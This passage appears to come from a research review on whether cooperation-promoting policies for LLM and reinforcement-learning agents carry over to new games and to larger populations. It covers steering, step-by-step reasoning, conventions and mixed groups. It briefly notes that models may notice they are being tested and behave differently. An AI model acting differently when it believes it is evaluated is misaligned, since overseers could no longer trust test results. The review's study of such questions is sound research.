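Agents trained in a single kitchen with two methods designed to prepare them for new partners scored zero in all 100 new kitchens when paired with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained in many kitchens could still work together. They also outperformed the single-kitchen agents in five standard kitchens where only the single-kitchen agents had practised.

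Results were more mixed when eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than those from one of the methods that used varied partners, but lower than those from the best single-kitchen method, E3T. Participants still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as better to work with, and these agents bumped into people less often. The methods therefore rank differently by soup delivered than by the partner's experience.

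When Jha and colleagues gave their agents extra practice in one kitchen, the agents improved there but got worse in 100 new ones. Tuning a general agent on a single target game may likewise make it worse at other games.

This is the best-supported result about training for transfer among these studies, with repeated training and a large random sample of new layouts. But the range of games is narrow, because all the kitchens have the same rules and rewards, and both cooks always share the same score. Neither cook can gain by defecting, so the experiment can't show whether varied training helps in social dilemmas. It does suggest an experiment that trains language models on many different dilemmas and tests them on kinds of dilemma left out of training.

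### Step-by-step reasoning in four games

The clearest change of sign among these studies comes from a very simple policy. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) asked four models either to name an action directly or to reason step by step first. The models played copies of themselves for 50 rounds in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt; the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go to the same event but disagree about which; and Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ.

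The outcome was the distance between how often the players chose each action and the nearest *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The table shows how much step-by-step reasoning changed the distance. A negative number means play moved closer to equilibrium.

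| Game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.00 | −2.00 | −1.56 | −1.71 |
| Battle of the Sexes | +0.36 | +0.14 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Stag Hunt | +0.29 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.09 | +0.23 | +0.25 | +0.53 |

There were 15 runs per cell for the smallest model and 10 for the others. For Llama-3-70B, reasoning moved play to equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma but away from it in the other three games, where each increase in distance from equilibrium was more than three standard errors above zero. Reasoning therefore does not consistently bring language models closer to equilibrium in these games.

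Two features of the design make the reversal less surprising. Without reasoning, every model was already at or very near an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so any change there had to increase the distance from equilibrium. The instructions for the Prisoner's Dilemma also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, while those for the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes named none, but the results didn't change when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed that statement in a separate test.

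The reversal also depends on which outcome is measured. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from full cooperation to equilibrium cuts each player's earnings from 3 points a round to 1. In the Battle of the Sexes, players who move away from equilibrium fail to coordinate more often, which also tends to lower their earnings. Reasoning therefore probably reduced Llama-3-70B's earnings in both games.

### Steering a model from the inside

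Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the smallest model's internal state directly. At each word, a language model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The researchers compared these numbers across contrasting prompts and took the average difference as a direction, which they associate with cooperation. They then added more or less of that direction while the model computed its answer, a method called *steering*.

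In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding more of the steering direction at one layer steadily raised the probability of cooperating from zero to nearly one. This was the model's next-word probability on prompts with invented histories of play. The result covers a single decision by one model, so it doesn't show how a group of steered agents would behave over 50 rounds.

Whether such an effect carries over to another game depends on what the direction represents. Suppose the same push along that direction makes a model more likely to hunt hare in a Stag Hunt. Stag is the cooperative choice, and a group that switches from stag to hare loses points, so someone who calls this a cooperation direction would have to report that the effect reversed.

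Another reader could call the same result consistent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means leaving the equilibrium action. If both players in the Stag Hunt have been hunting stag, hunting hare also means leaving the equilibrium action. On this reading, the direction has the same effect in both games, and only the names of the actions make it look like a reversal.

Both descriptions fit the two games, so choosing between them requires another test. If the direction makes the model leave the equilibrium, the same push should make it hunt stag in a Stag Hunt where both players have been hunting hare, since that is also an equilibrium. If the model still favours hare, that description is wrong. The Battle of the Sexes would also help, because it has equilibria to leave but neither action is plainly more cooperative. Under either description, a researcher who planned to use the direction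 to make agents cooperate should count the move towards hare as a reversal, because the policy would worsen the outcome it was meant to improve.

Another test by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggests a third reading, that the models' choices depend heavily on how the actions are labeled. The three larger models always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered directly. They still did so when the game's name was removed or its payoffs were rescaled, but not when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 random games with neutral labels, no model always cooperated in any dilemma. If the steering direction mostly represents a response to those two words, one shouldn't expect it to work in a game about fish or prices. Tests of steering in a second game should therefore use several sets of labels.

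### What carried over

The table sorts the main results by how well the effect carried over. "Runs" means independent runs for each condition.

| Policy | Source and target | Runs | What happened in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carried over** | | | |
| Training in many kitchens (Jha and colleagues) | Overcooked to new layouts of Overcooked | 6 training runs | Agents worked with new partners in 100 new kitchens |
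| One trained seed (Hsing and colleagues) | Red-Black Game to new stories and models | 5 to 10 per story | Cooperation rose on average, by varying amounts |
| Training to cooperate (Hsing and colleagues) | Red-Black Game to Sugarscape | Not reported | Completed trades rose from 21.6% to 91.5% when all agents had the training |
| **Carried over in part** | | | |
| Seeds among untrained agents (Hsing and colleagues) | Red-Black Game to Sugarscape | Not reported | Little change in how untrained agents treated one another, except late on with 50% seeds |
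| One-word messages (Madmoun and Lahlou) | Stag Hunt to public goods with punishment | Not reported | Contributions rose; the effect on earnings is unclear at the lower multiplier |
| Training to maximise own payoff (Lu and colleagues) | Prisoner's Dilemma to Trust and Ultimatum Games | 50 sessions, apparently 1 training run | Closer to the goal in the first, further from it in the second |
| **Did not carry over** | | | |
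| Moral training (Lu and colleagues) | Prisoner's Dilemma to pricing | 3 | Lower prices than the rational agent, where the formula predicts higher ones |
| Advice from short games (Madmoun and Lahlou) | Short dilemmas to public goods with punishment | 29 or 30 | Earnings fell by 27.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos) | Prisoner's Dilemma to three other games | 10 or 15 | Llama-3-70B moved away from equilibrium instead of towards it |

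## From small simulated groups to large populations

Apart from the 100-agent Sugarscape simulation, the transfer tests with language models used groups of at most ten agents. Groups in real use can be far larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described about 1,200 interacting agents in its August 2026 report on a single security incident. Running a five-agent game another thousand times would give a very precise estimate of a policy's effect among five agents, but it wouldn't show the policy's effect among 1,200.

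### A larger group plays a different game

Adding players to a public goods game changes the incentives, because each point contributed returns M/N points to each player. The table compares a four-player game with two ways of scaling it up to 100 players. The first three rows give amounts per point contributed.

| | 4 players, M = 3 | 100 players, M = 3 | 100 players, M = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the contributor | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
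| Contributor's loss | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Group's gain | 2 | 2 | 74 |
| Fewest contributors who all come out ahead | 2 | 34 | 2 |

If M stays at 3, a contributor loses almost four times as much per point in the larger game, so a fall in cooperation could come from the weaker incentive rather than the number of players. Raising M to 75 keeps the contributor's loss the same but makes each contribution 37 times as valuable to the group. No choice of M keeps both fixed, so a researcher making a claim about group size has to state what was held constant.

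Which version is relevant usually depends on the target. If agents donate computing time to a shared pool, each agent's share of a donation shrinks as the group grows, as with a fixed M. If they fix bugs in shared code, every agent gets the full benefit of each fix regardless of group size, as with a fixed return.

Group size also changes how often the same two agents meet. If agents are paired at random for ten rounds, an agent in a group of four meets each of the others about three times, while an agent in a group of 100 never meets most of the others. A policy that works through reputation or revenge will probably be weaker in the larger group, even if the payoffs of each encounter stay the same.

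### Effects that grow and then vanish

Suppose a joint task succeeds only if every agent does its part, and a policy raises each agent's chance of doing so from 0.90 to 0.95. If agents fail independently, a group of n agents succeeds with probability 0.90ⁿ without the policy and 0.95ⁿ with it.

| Agents | Success without the policy | Success with the policy | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
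| 4 | 65.6% | 81.5% | 15.8 |
| 8 | 43.0% | 66.3% | 23.3 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 25.5 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 35.8% | 23.7 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 19.4% | 15.9 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

The gain in the group's success rate peaks at about 26 percentage points with 13 agents, then nearly disappears as the group grows, even though the policy has the same effect on each agent at every group size. A group of 100 is over 200 times as likely to succeed with the policy, but it still fails more than 99% of the time.

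The result depends heavily on how many agents must succeed. If the task needs only 93 of the 100 agents, the same policy raises the chance of success from about 21% to 87%. The result also depends on the agents failing independently, which copies of one model may not do. If all the copies always succeeded or failed together, the gain would be 5 percentage points at every group size.

Experiments with people have found a similar problem. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had players choose an effort level and paid each player according to their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Everyone earned the most if all chose the highest effort. Pairs who stayed together mostly did so, but large groups soon fell to the lowest effort. One explanation is that a large group is more likely to contain somebody who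 plays safe, which makes high effort riskier for everyone else.

### Conventions in populations of language models

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how language models settle on a shared word in populations of two to thousands of agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters and never sees the whole population.

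Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% at four increasing population sizes. In a small population, either word can win if it gains an early lead by chance. These chance effects average out in a large population, so the word that the interaction favours wins every time. The 63% rate in the smallest population was therefore a poor estimate of the rate in large ones.

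The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word in the pair.

Size can also change the direction of the result. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Smaller groups didn't show this reversal, so repeating a five-agent test would not have revealed it. These results show which option populations settle on, not the effect of a policy, but a policy's effect could also depend on population size. A small change to the agents' responses might slightly change the odds in small groups and reverse the result in every large one.

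Running thousands of live models would have been expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded each model's response probabilities for every possible memory. There are only 1,365 possible memories, because the game has two words and agents remember five encounters. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these records, and the results closely matched those from live models. The method suits this game because an agent's memory is so short. Agents that hold long conversations have too many possible memories to list.

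For an infinitely large population, an equation replaces the simulation. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories i and j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i moves to memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k and the second counts agents that arrive. Nothing in the equation is random, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome. Simulations follow it closely above a certain size, which is why the behaviour of very large populations can be easier to predict than that of medium-sized ones.

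### Why some large groups fail to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found instead that agreement became harder as groups grew. Their agents choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of everyone else's current opinions and picks its own.

Let m be the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

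P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. With β = 3, an agent joins the majority 77% of the time, and the majority grows. With β = 1, it joins 60% of the time, which just reproduces the split. With β = 0.5, the figure is 55%, and the majority shrinks.

Unanimity requires a stronger pull. In a group that already agrees, an agent breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β). To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β has to exceed roughly (ln N)/2, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required pull therefore rises with group size, while the measured pull fell in most models. The measured pull dropped below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The last figure is somewhat uncertain because the test of how long GPT-4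 Turbo took to agree had only one run at 1,000 agents. These are all older models, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a single-author preprint, attributes the weaker pull in larger groups to the difficulty of reading long lists. Itkin repeated the test on six models and found that a 75-to-25 majority was easy to detect at any length, but some models found weaker majorities harder to detect as the list grew. GPT-4o's pull stopped declining with size when the prompt included a count of each side. Itkin didn't control separately for the extra sentence this added to the prompt, but GPT-4o also showed no decline with size when asked only which opinion was more common.

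Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, identified the majority without error at every group size tested. Itkin also reports no size limit for a DeepSeek model with a constant β of about 1.9, but this uses a weaker criterion, that β exceeds 1. By the standard De Marzo and colleagues used, DeepSeek groups larger than about 45 would settle at roughly 97% agreement and rarely become unanimous. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the task needs every agent to agree.

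Together, these experiments suggest that what agents can see matters at least as much as group size. Showing agents a running tally could seem useless in groups of ten but make a large difference in groups of 1,000, at least for a model like GPT-4o.

### A policy for a few and a policy for all

A test that gives the policy to a few agents measures what economists call a *partial equilibrium effect*, the effect when everyone else behaves much as before. If all agents get the policy, other agents' behaviour and the competition for resources also change, and the effect that includes these changes is a *general equilibrium effect*. EGAP gives the hypothetical example of a training scheme that helps a small group of workers get skilled jobs. If skilled jobs are limited, training everyone could improve skills without improving job placement.

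In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon and colleagues (2013) randomly varied the share of eligible young job seekers who were offered job-search help across local labour markets in France. Those offered help were more likely to find stable work than those who weren't. However, some of that gain came at the expense of job seekers in the same area who got no offer, and the programme had little net benefit.

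The same can happen among software agents. Suppose 100 agents compete for 40 slots on a computing cluster, and agents under the policy learn to submit their requests earlier. Those agents go to the front of the queue, and the order within each group is random.

| Agents under the policy | Chance of a slot with the policy | Chance of a slot without it | Average over all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 40% |
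| 10 | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 70 | 57% | 0% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | – | 40% |

With ten agents under the policy, a comparison within the run shows a gain of 67 percentage points. But the number of slots never changes, so the effect on the whole group is zero, whatever share of agents is under the policy. Measuring a policy's effect on a group therefore requires comparing whole runs with and without it.

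Testing a policy on a few agents can also make it look worse than it is. An agent that learns a more efficient message format gains nothing while no other agent can read it, but the format may help a lot once everyone uses it.

### Mixed groups

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues tested in *The Power of Stories* whether stories about teamwork make language models cooperate. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B played a five-round public goods game with M = 1.5. Each agent's instructions included a "bedtime story" that supposedly influenced its behaviour. Eight stories were about cooperation. The controls were two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise reward, and no instruction.

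In groups of four where everyone had the same story, some cooperation stories led to nearly full contributions, well above the controls. The ranking of the stories stayed roughly the same in groups of 16 and 32, and the gap between the cooperation stories and the controls widened. But M stayed at 1.5, so the return per unit contributed fell from 0.375 in groups of four to 0.047 in groups of 32. The wider gap could come from the larger groups or from the weaker incentive.

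The researchers also mixed stories within groups of four and report that this reversed the effect. Agents told to maximise their reward earned the most, and some agents given cooperation stories earned the least. The reversal follows almost directly from the rules, because a free-rider always ends with more than the contributors in its group. If each agent starts with 10 tokens and three of the four contribute everything, the contributors end with 11.25 each and the free-rider with 21.25.

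Uniform groups, by contrast, are compared with each other. Four full contributors end with 15 tokens each, and four free-riders end with 10 each. The sign therefore changes because the mixed-group comparison is between agents in the same group, not between groups. The change doesn't show that mixing the stories made groups contribute less. The mixed groups had only four agents, so they also don't show what happens in a large mixed population.

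Hsing and colleagues varied the size of mixed groups. They placed one agent trained to argue for cooperation in Red-Black Game teams of 5, 10 and 15, with five runs for each of two stories. The table shows cooperation rates.

| Team size | Trade wars, no seed | Trade wars, one seed | Computer chips, no seed | Computer chips, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 36% | 38% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
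| 15 | 52% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

In the trade-war story, one seed raised cooperation by 4 percentage points in teams of five but by 58 in teams of ten, even though it made up a smaller share of the larger team. The effect fell to 48 points in teams of 15 because teams without a seed cooperated more, so there was less room for improvement. Hsing and colleagues conclude that training a fixed minority is enough even as the population grows.

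That goes well beyond teams of 15. A debate in which everyone hears every argument would be impractical with 1,000 agents, and the seeds had much less influence when agents talked in pairs in Sugarscape.

The share of committed agents needed to replace an established convention with another can also depend on population size. *Indirect tipping* (2026) simulates populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents and finds that the smallest sufficient share approaches the prediction for an infinite population as size increases. A threshold measured in a small population may therefore be wrong for a large one, though a model of the large population can help correct it.

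### More helpful agents can be worse

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, give a mathematical model in which a few helpful agents improve a group but adding more does not always improve it further. Ordinary individuals on a network play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy those who earn more. Bots occupy some places on the network, where they reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

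If each individual has k neighbours, and cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, then cooperation becomes more common than defection once the share of bots exceeds

(k × c/b − 1)/(k − 1).

In the main example, k is 4 and c/b is 2/7, so the threshold is about 5%. Even neutral bots, which give no payoff to anyone, help cooperation once they make up about 17% of the network, because they reduce contact between cooperators and defectors. In simulations with 800 places, cooperation peaked when bots held 40–50% of them and declined at higher shares.

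Fu and colleagues explain that too many bots separate cooperators from one another and stop cooperation from spreading by imitation. This effect depends partly on the main model's assumption that ordinary individuals copy only one another. If they could also copy the bots, having many cooperative bots might do less harm. An extension of the model includes this possibility, but the formula above doesn't. Fu and colleagues used theory and simulation and did not test the result on people.

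Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found a different pattern in an experiment that mixed people with language-model agents in a game about describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners wrote descriptions separately, then saw each other's text and a similarity score. The outcome measure was the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions.

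| Share of AI agents | Similarity | Change from all-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Here the results were worst at the middle shares. A researcher who tested only the 12.5% and 75% shares would have concluded that AI agents make agreement slightly easier and missed the large losses in between. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a smaller one at the 33.3% share, similarity rose to 0.725, so the loss depends on the model as well as the share.

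Groups with similar scores can also reach different outcomes. Groups that were 12.5% AI agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Groups that were 75% AI agents used words such as "triangle" and "square", and comparisons with real objects almost disappeared.

The exact pattern is uncertain because the 12.5% condition had only three AI agents, which implies 24 participants and possibly a single group. If so, the small p-values reflect differences within that group and don't measure how much another group of 24 would differ. The model and the experiment still give good reason not to interpolate linearly between two tested shares.

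### Studying agents instead of games

One response to these difficulties is to stop using toy games and study the properties of agents instead. Simple games leave out much of what matters in real use, and complicated ones make it hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models may also notice that they are being tested. An agent that lacks stable goals may cooperate through incompetence, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

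Under this proposal, researchers would measure properties such as how reliably an agent keeps commitments when breaking them would benefit it, how much it values future rewards and how easily others can exploit it. They would test each property in many different tasks, and separately establish how the property affects group outcomes.

The reliability calculation lets us predict the result for 100 agents without running them, if we know that each agent is 95% reliable, that failures are independent and that the task needs every agent to succeed. Flint and colleagues similarly used the responses of individual models to simulate thousands of agents.

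Their results also show how this can go wrong. Before any interaction, the four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Measuring initial preferences would not have predicted this difference, because the outcome depended on how each model responded to its recent encounters. A model's pull towards the majority is also hard to treat as fixed, because for several models it changes with the number of opinions on the list.

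Measuring agents' properties is therefore a good way to generate predictions, but researchers still need to run groups of agents in games to learn which properties matter and how they combine. Supporters of the proposal accept using simulations this way, to test specific hypotheses. The better experiment is to measure the agents first, predict what will happen in a larger group or a new game, and then run that group or game.

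### Running a series of sizes

The following procedure applies that approach to group size.

1. Choose the policy, the baseline and the outcome, and state what stays fixed as the group grows, such as M or M/N.
2. Run several sizes, each about twice the last, with and without the policy. The baseline needs new runs at every size because it may change too, as it did in the Red-Black Game.
3. Before running each new size, write down the expected effect with an interval, along with the prediction of at least one rival explanation.
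4. At two or more sizes, vary the share of agents under the policy, for example 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Record the outcomes of agents with and without the policy separately, as well as the group's average.
5. Repeat whole populations, because a single run with 1,000 agents is still one observation.
6. Report the largest size and the range of shares tested, and label anything beyond them as a prediction.

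The reliability example shows why the third step matters. With 4, 8 and 16 agents, the policy gains about 16, 23 and 25 percentage points. A straight line through these results, with each doubling of the number of agents counted as an equal step, predicts a gain of 31 points at 32 agents. The true gain is 16. Testing at 32 agents would let the researcher learn that the line is wrong there before using it to predict the gain at 1,000. A prediction based on the task's rule would have been right.

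The outcome measure also needs checking, because some measures change with population size even when individuals behave the same way. Itkin simulated an economy whose households followed rules fitted to examples of work and spending decisions. The correlation between unemployment and wage inflation went from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because averaging over more households following the same rules reduced noise. A policy tested with 20 households in one study and 500 in another could appear to have a different effect for this reason alone.

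Large runs are expensive because the number of decisions grows with the group size. Twenty matched pairs of ten-round runs take 2,000 decisions with five agents and 400,000 with 1,000. If every agent also reads about every other agent, the total text grows with the square of the group size, so 1,000 agents would read about 40,000 times as much as five.

Replacing the language models with simpler approximations can make a long series practical to run. Itkin replaces each model with a formula with two to twelve parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers. An even simpler approximation treats the whole population as copies of one average agent. If all agents react to the same population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so it is a tenth as large with 100 times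 as many agents. If each community has its own news feed, the error stops shrinking at some point however large the population becomes, and the researcher has to model the communities separately.

Itkin registered these predictions in advance and tested them on thirteen sets of responses from five companies' models. The core predictions held for twelve. However, the simulated populations consisted of the fitted formulas, so the test shows when averaging works, but not that live models in a large group will keep behaving like the formulas. A researcher should run live models at several group sizes, check that the formulas reproduce the policy's effect at each, and only then use the formulas for larger populations.

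Suppose such a series uses live models in groups of 5 to 160 and finds a steady benefit from fines. The researcher could claim that fines help "in groups of 5 to 160 copies of this model, with a return of 0.75 per unit contributed and every agent subject to fines". A company with 1,200 agents would still be extrapolating to a group more than seven times as large as the largest one tested. It would need either a tested model of how the effect changes with size or a run closer to its own scale.
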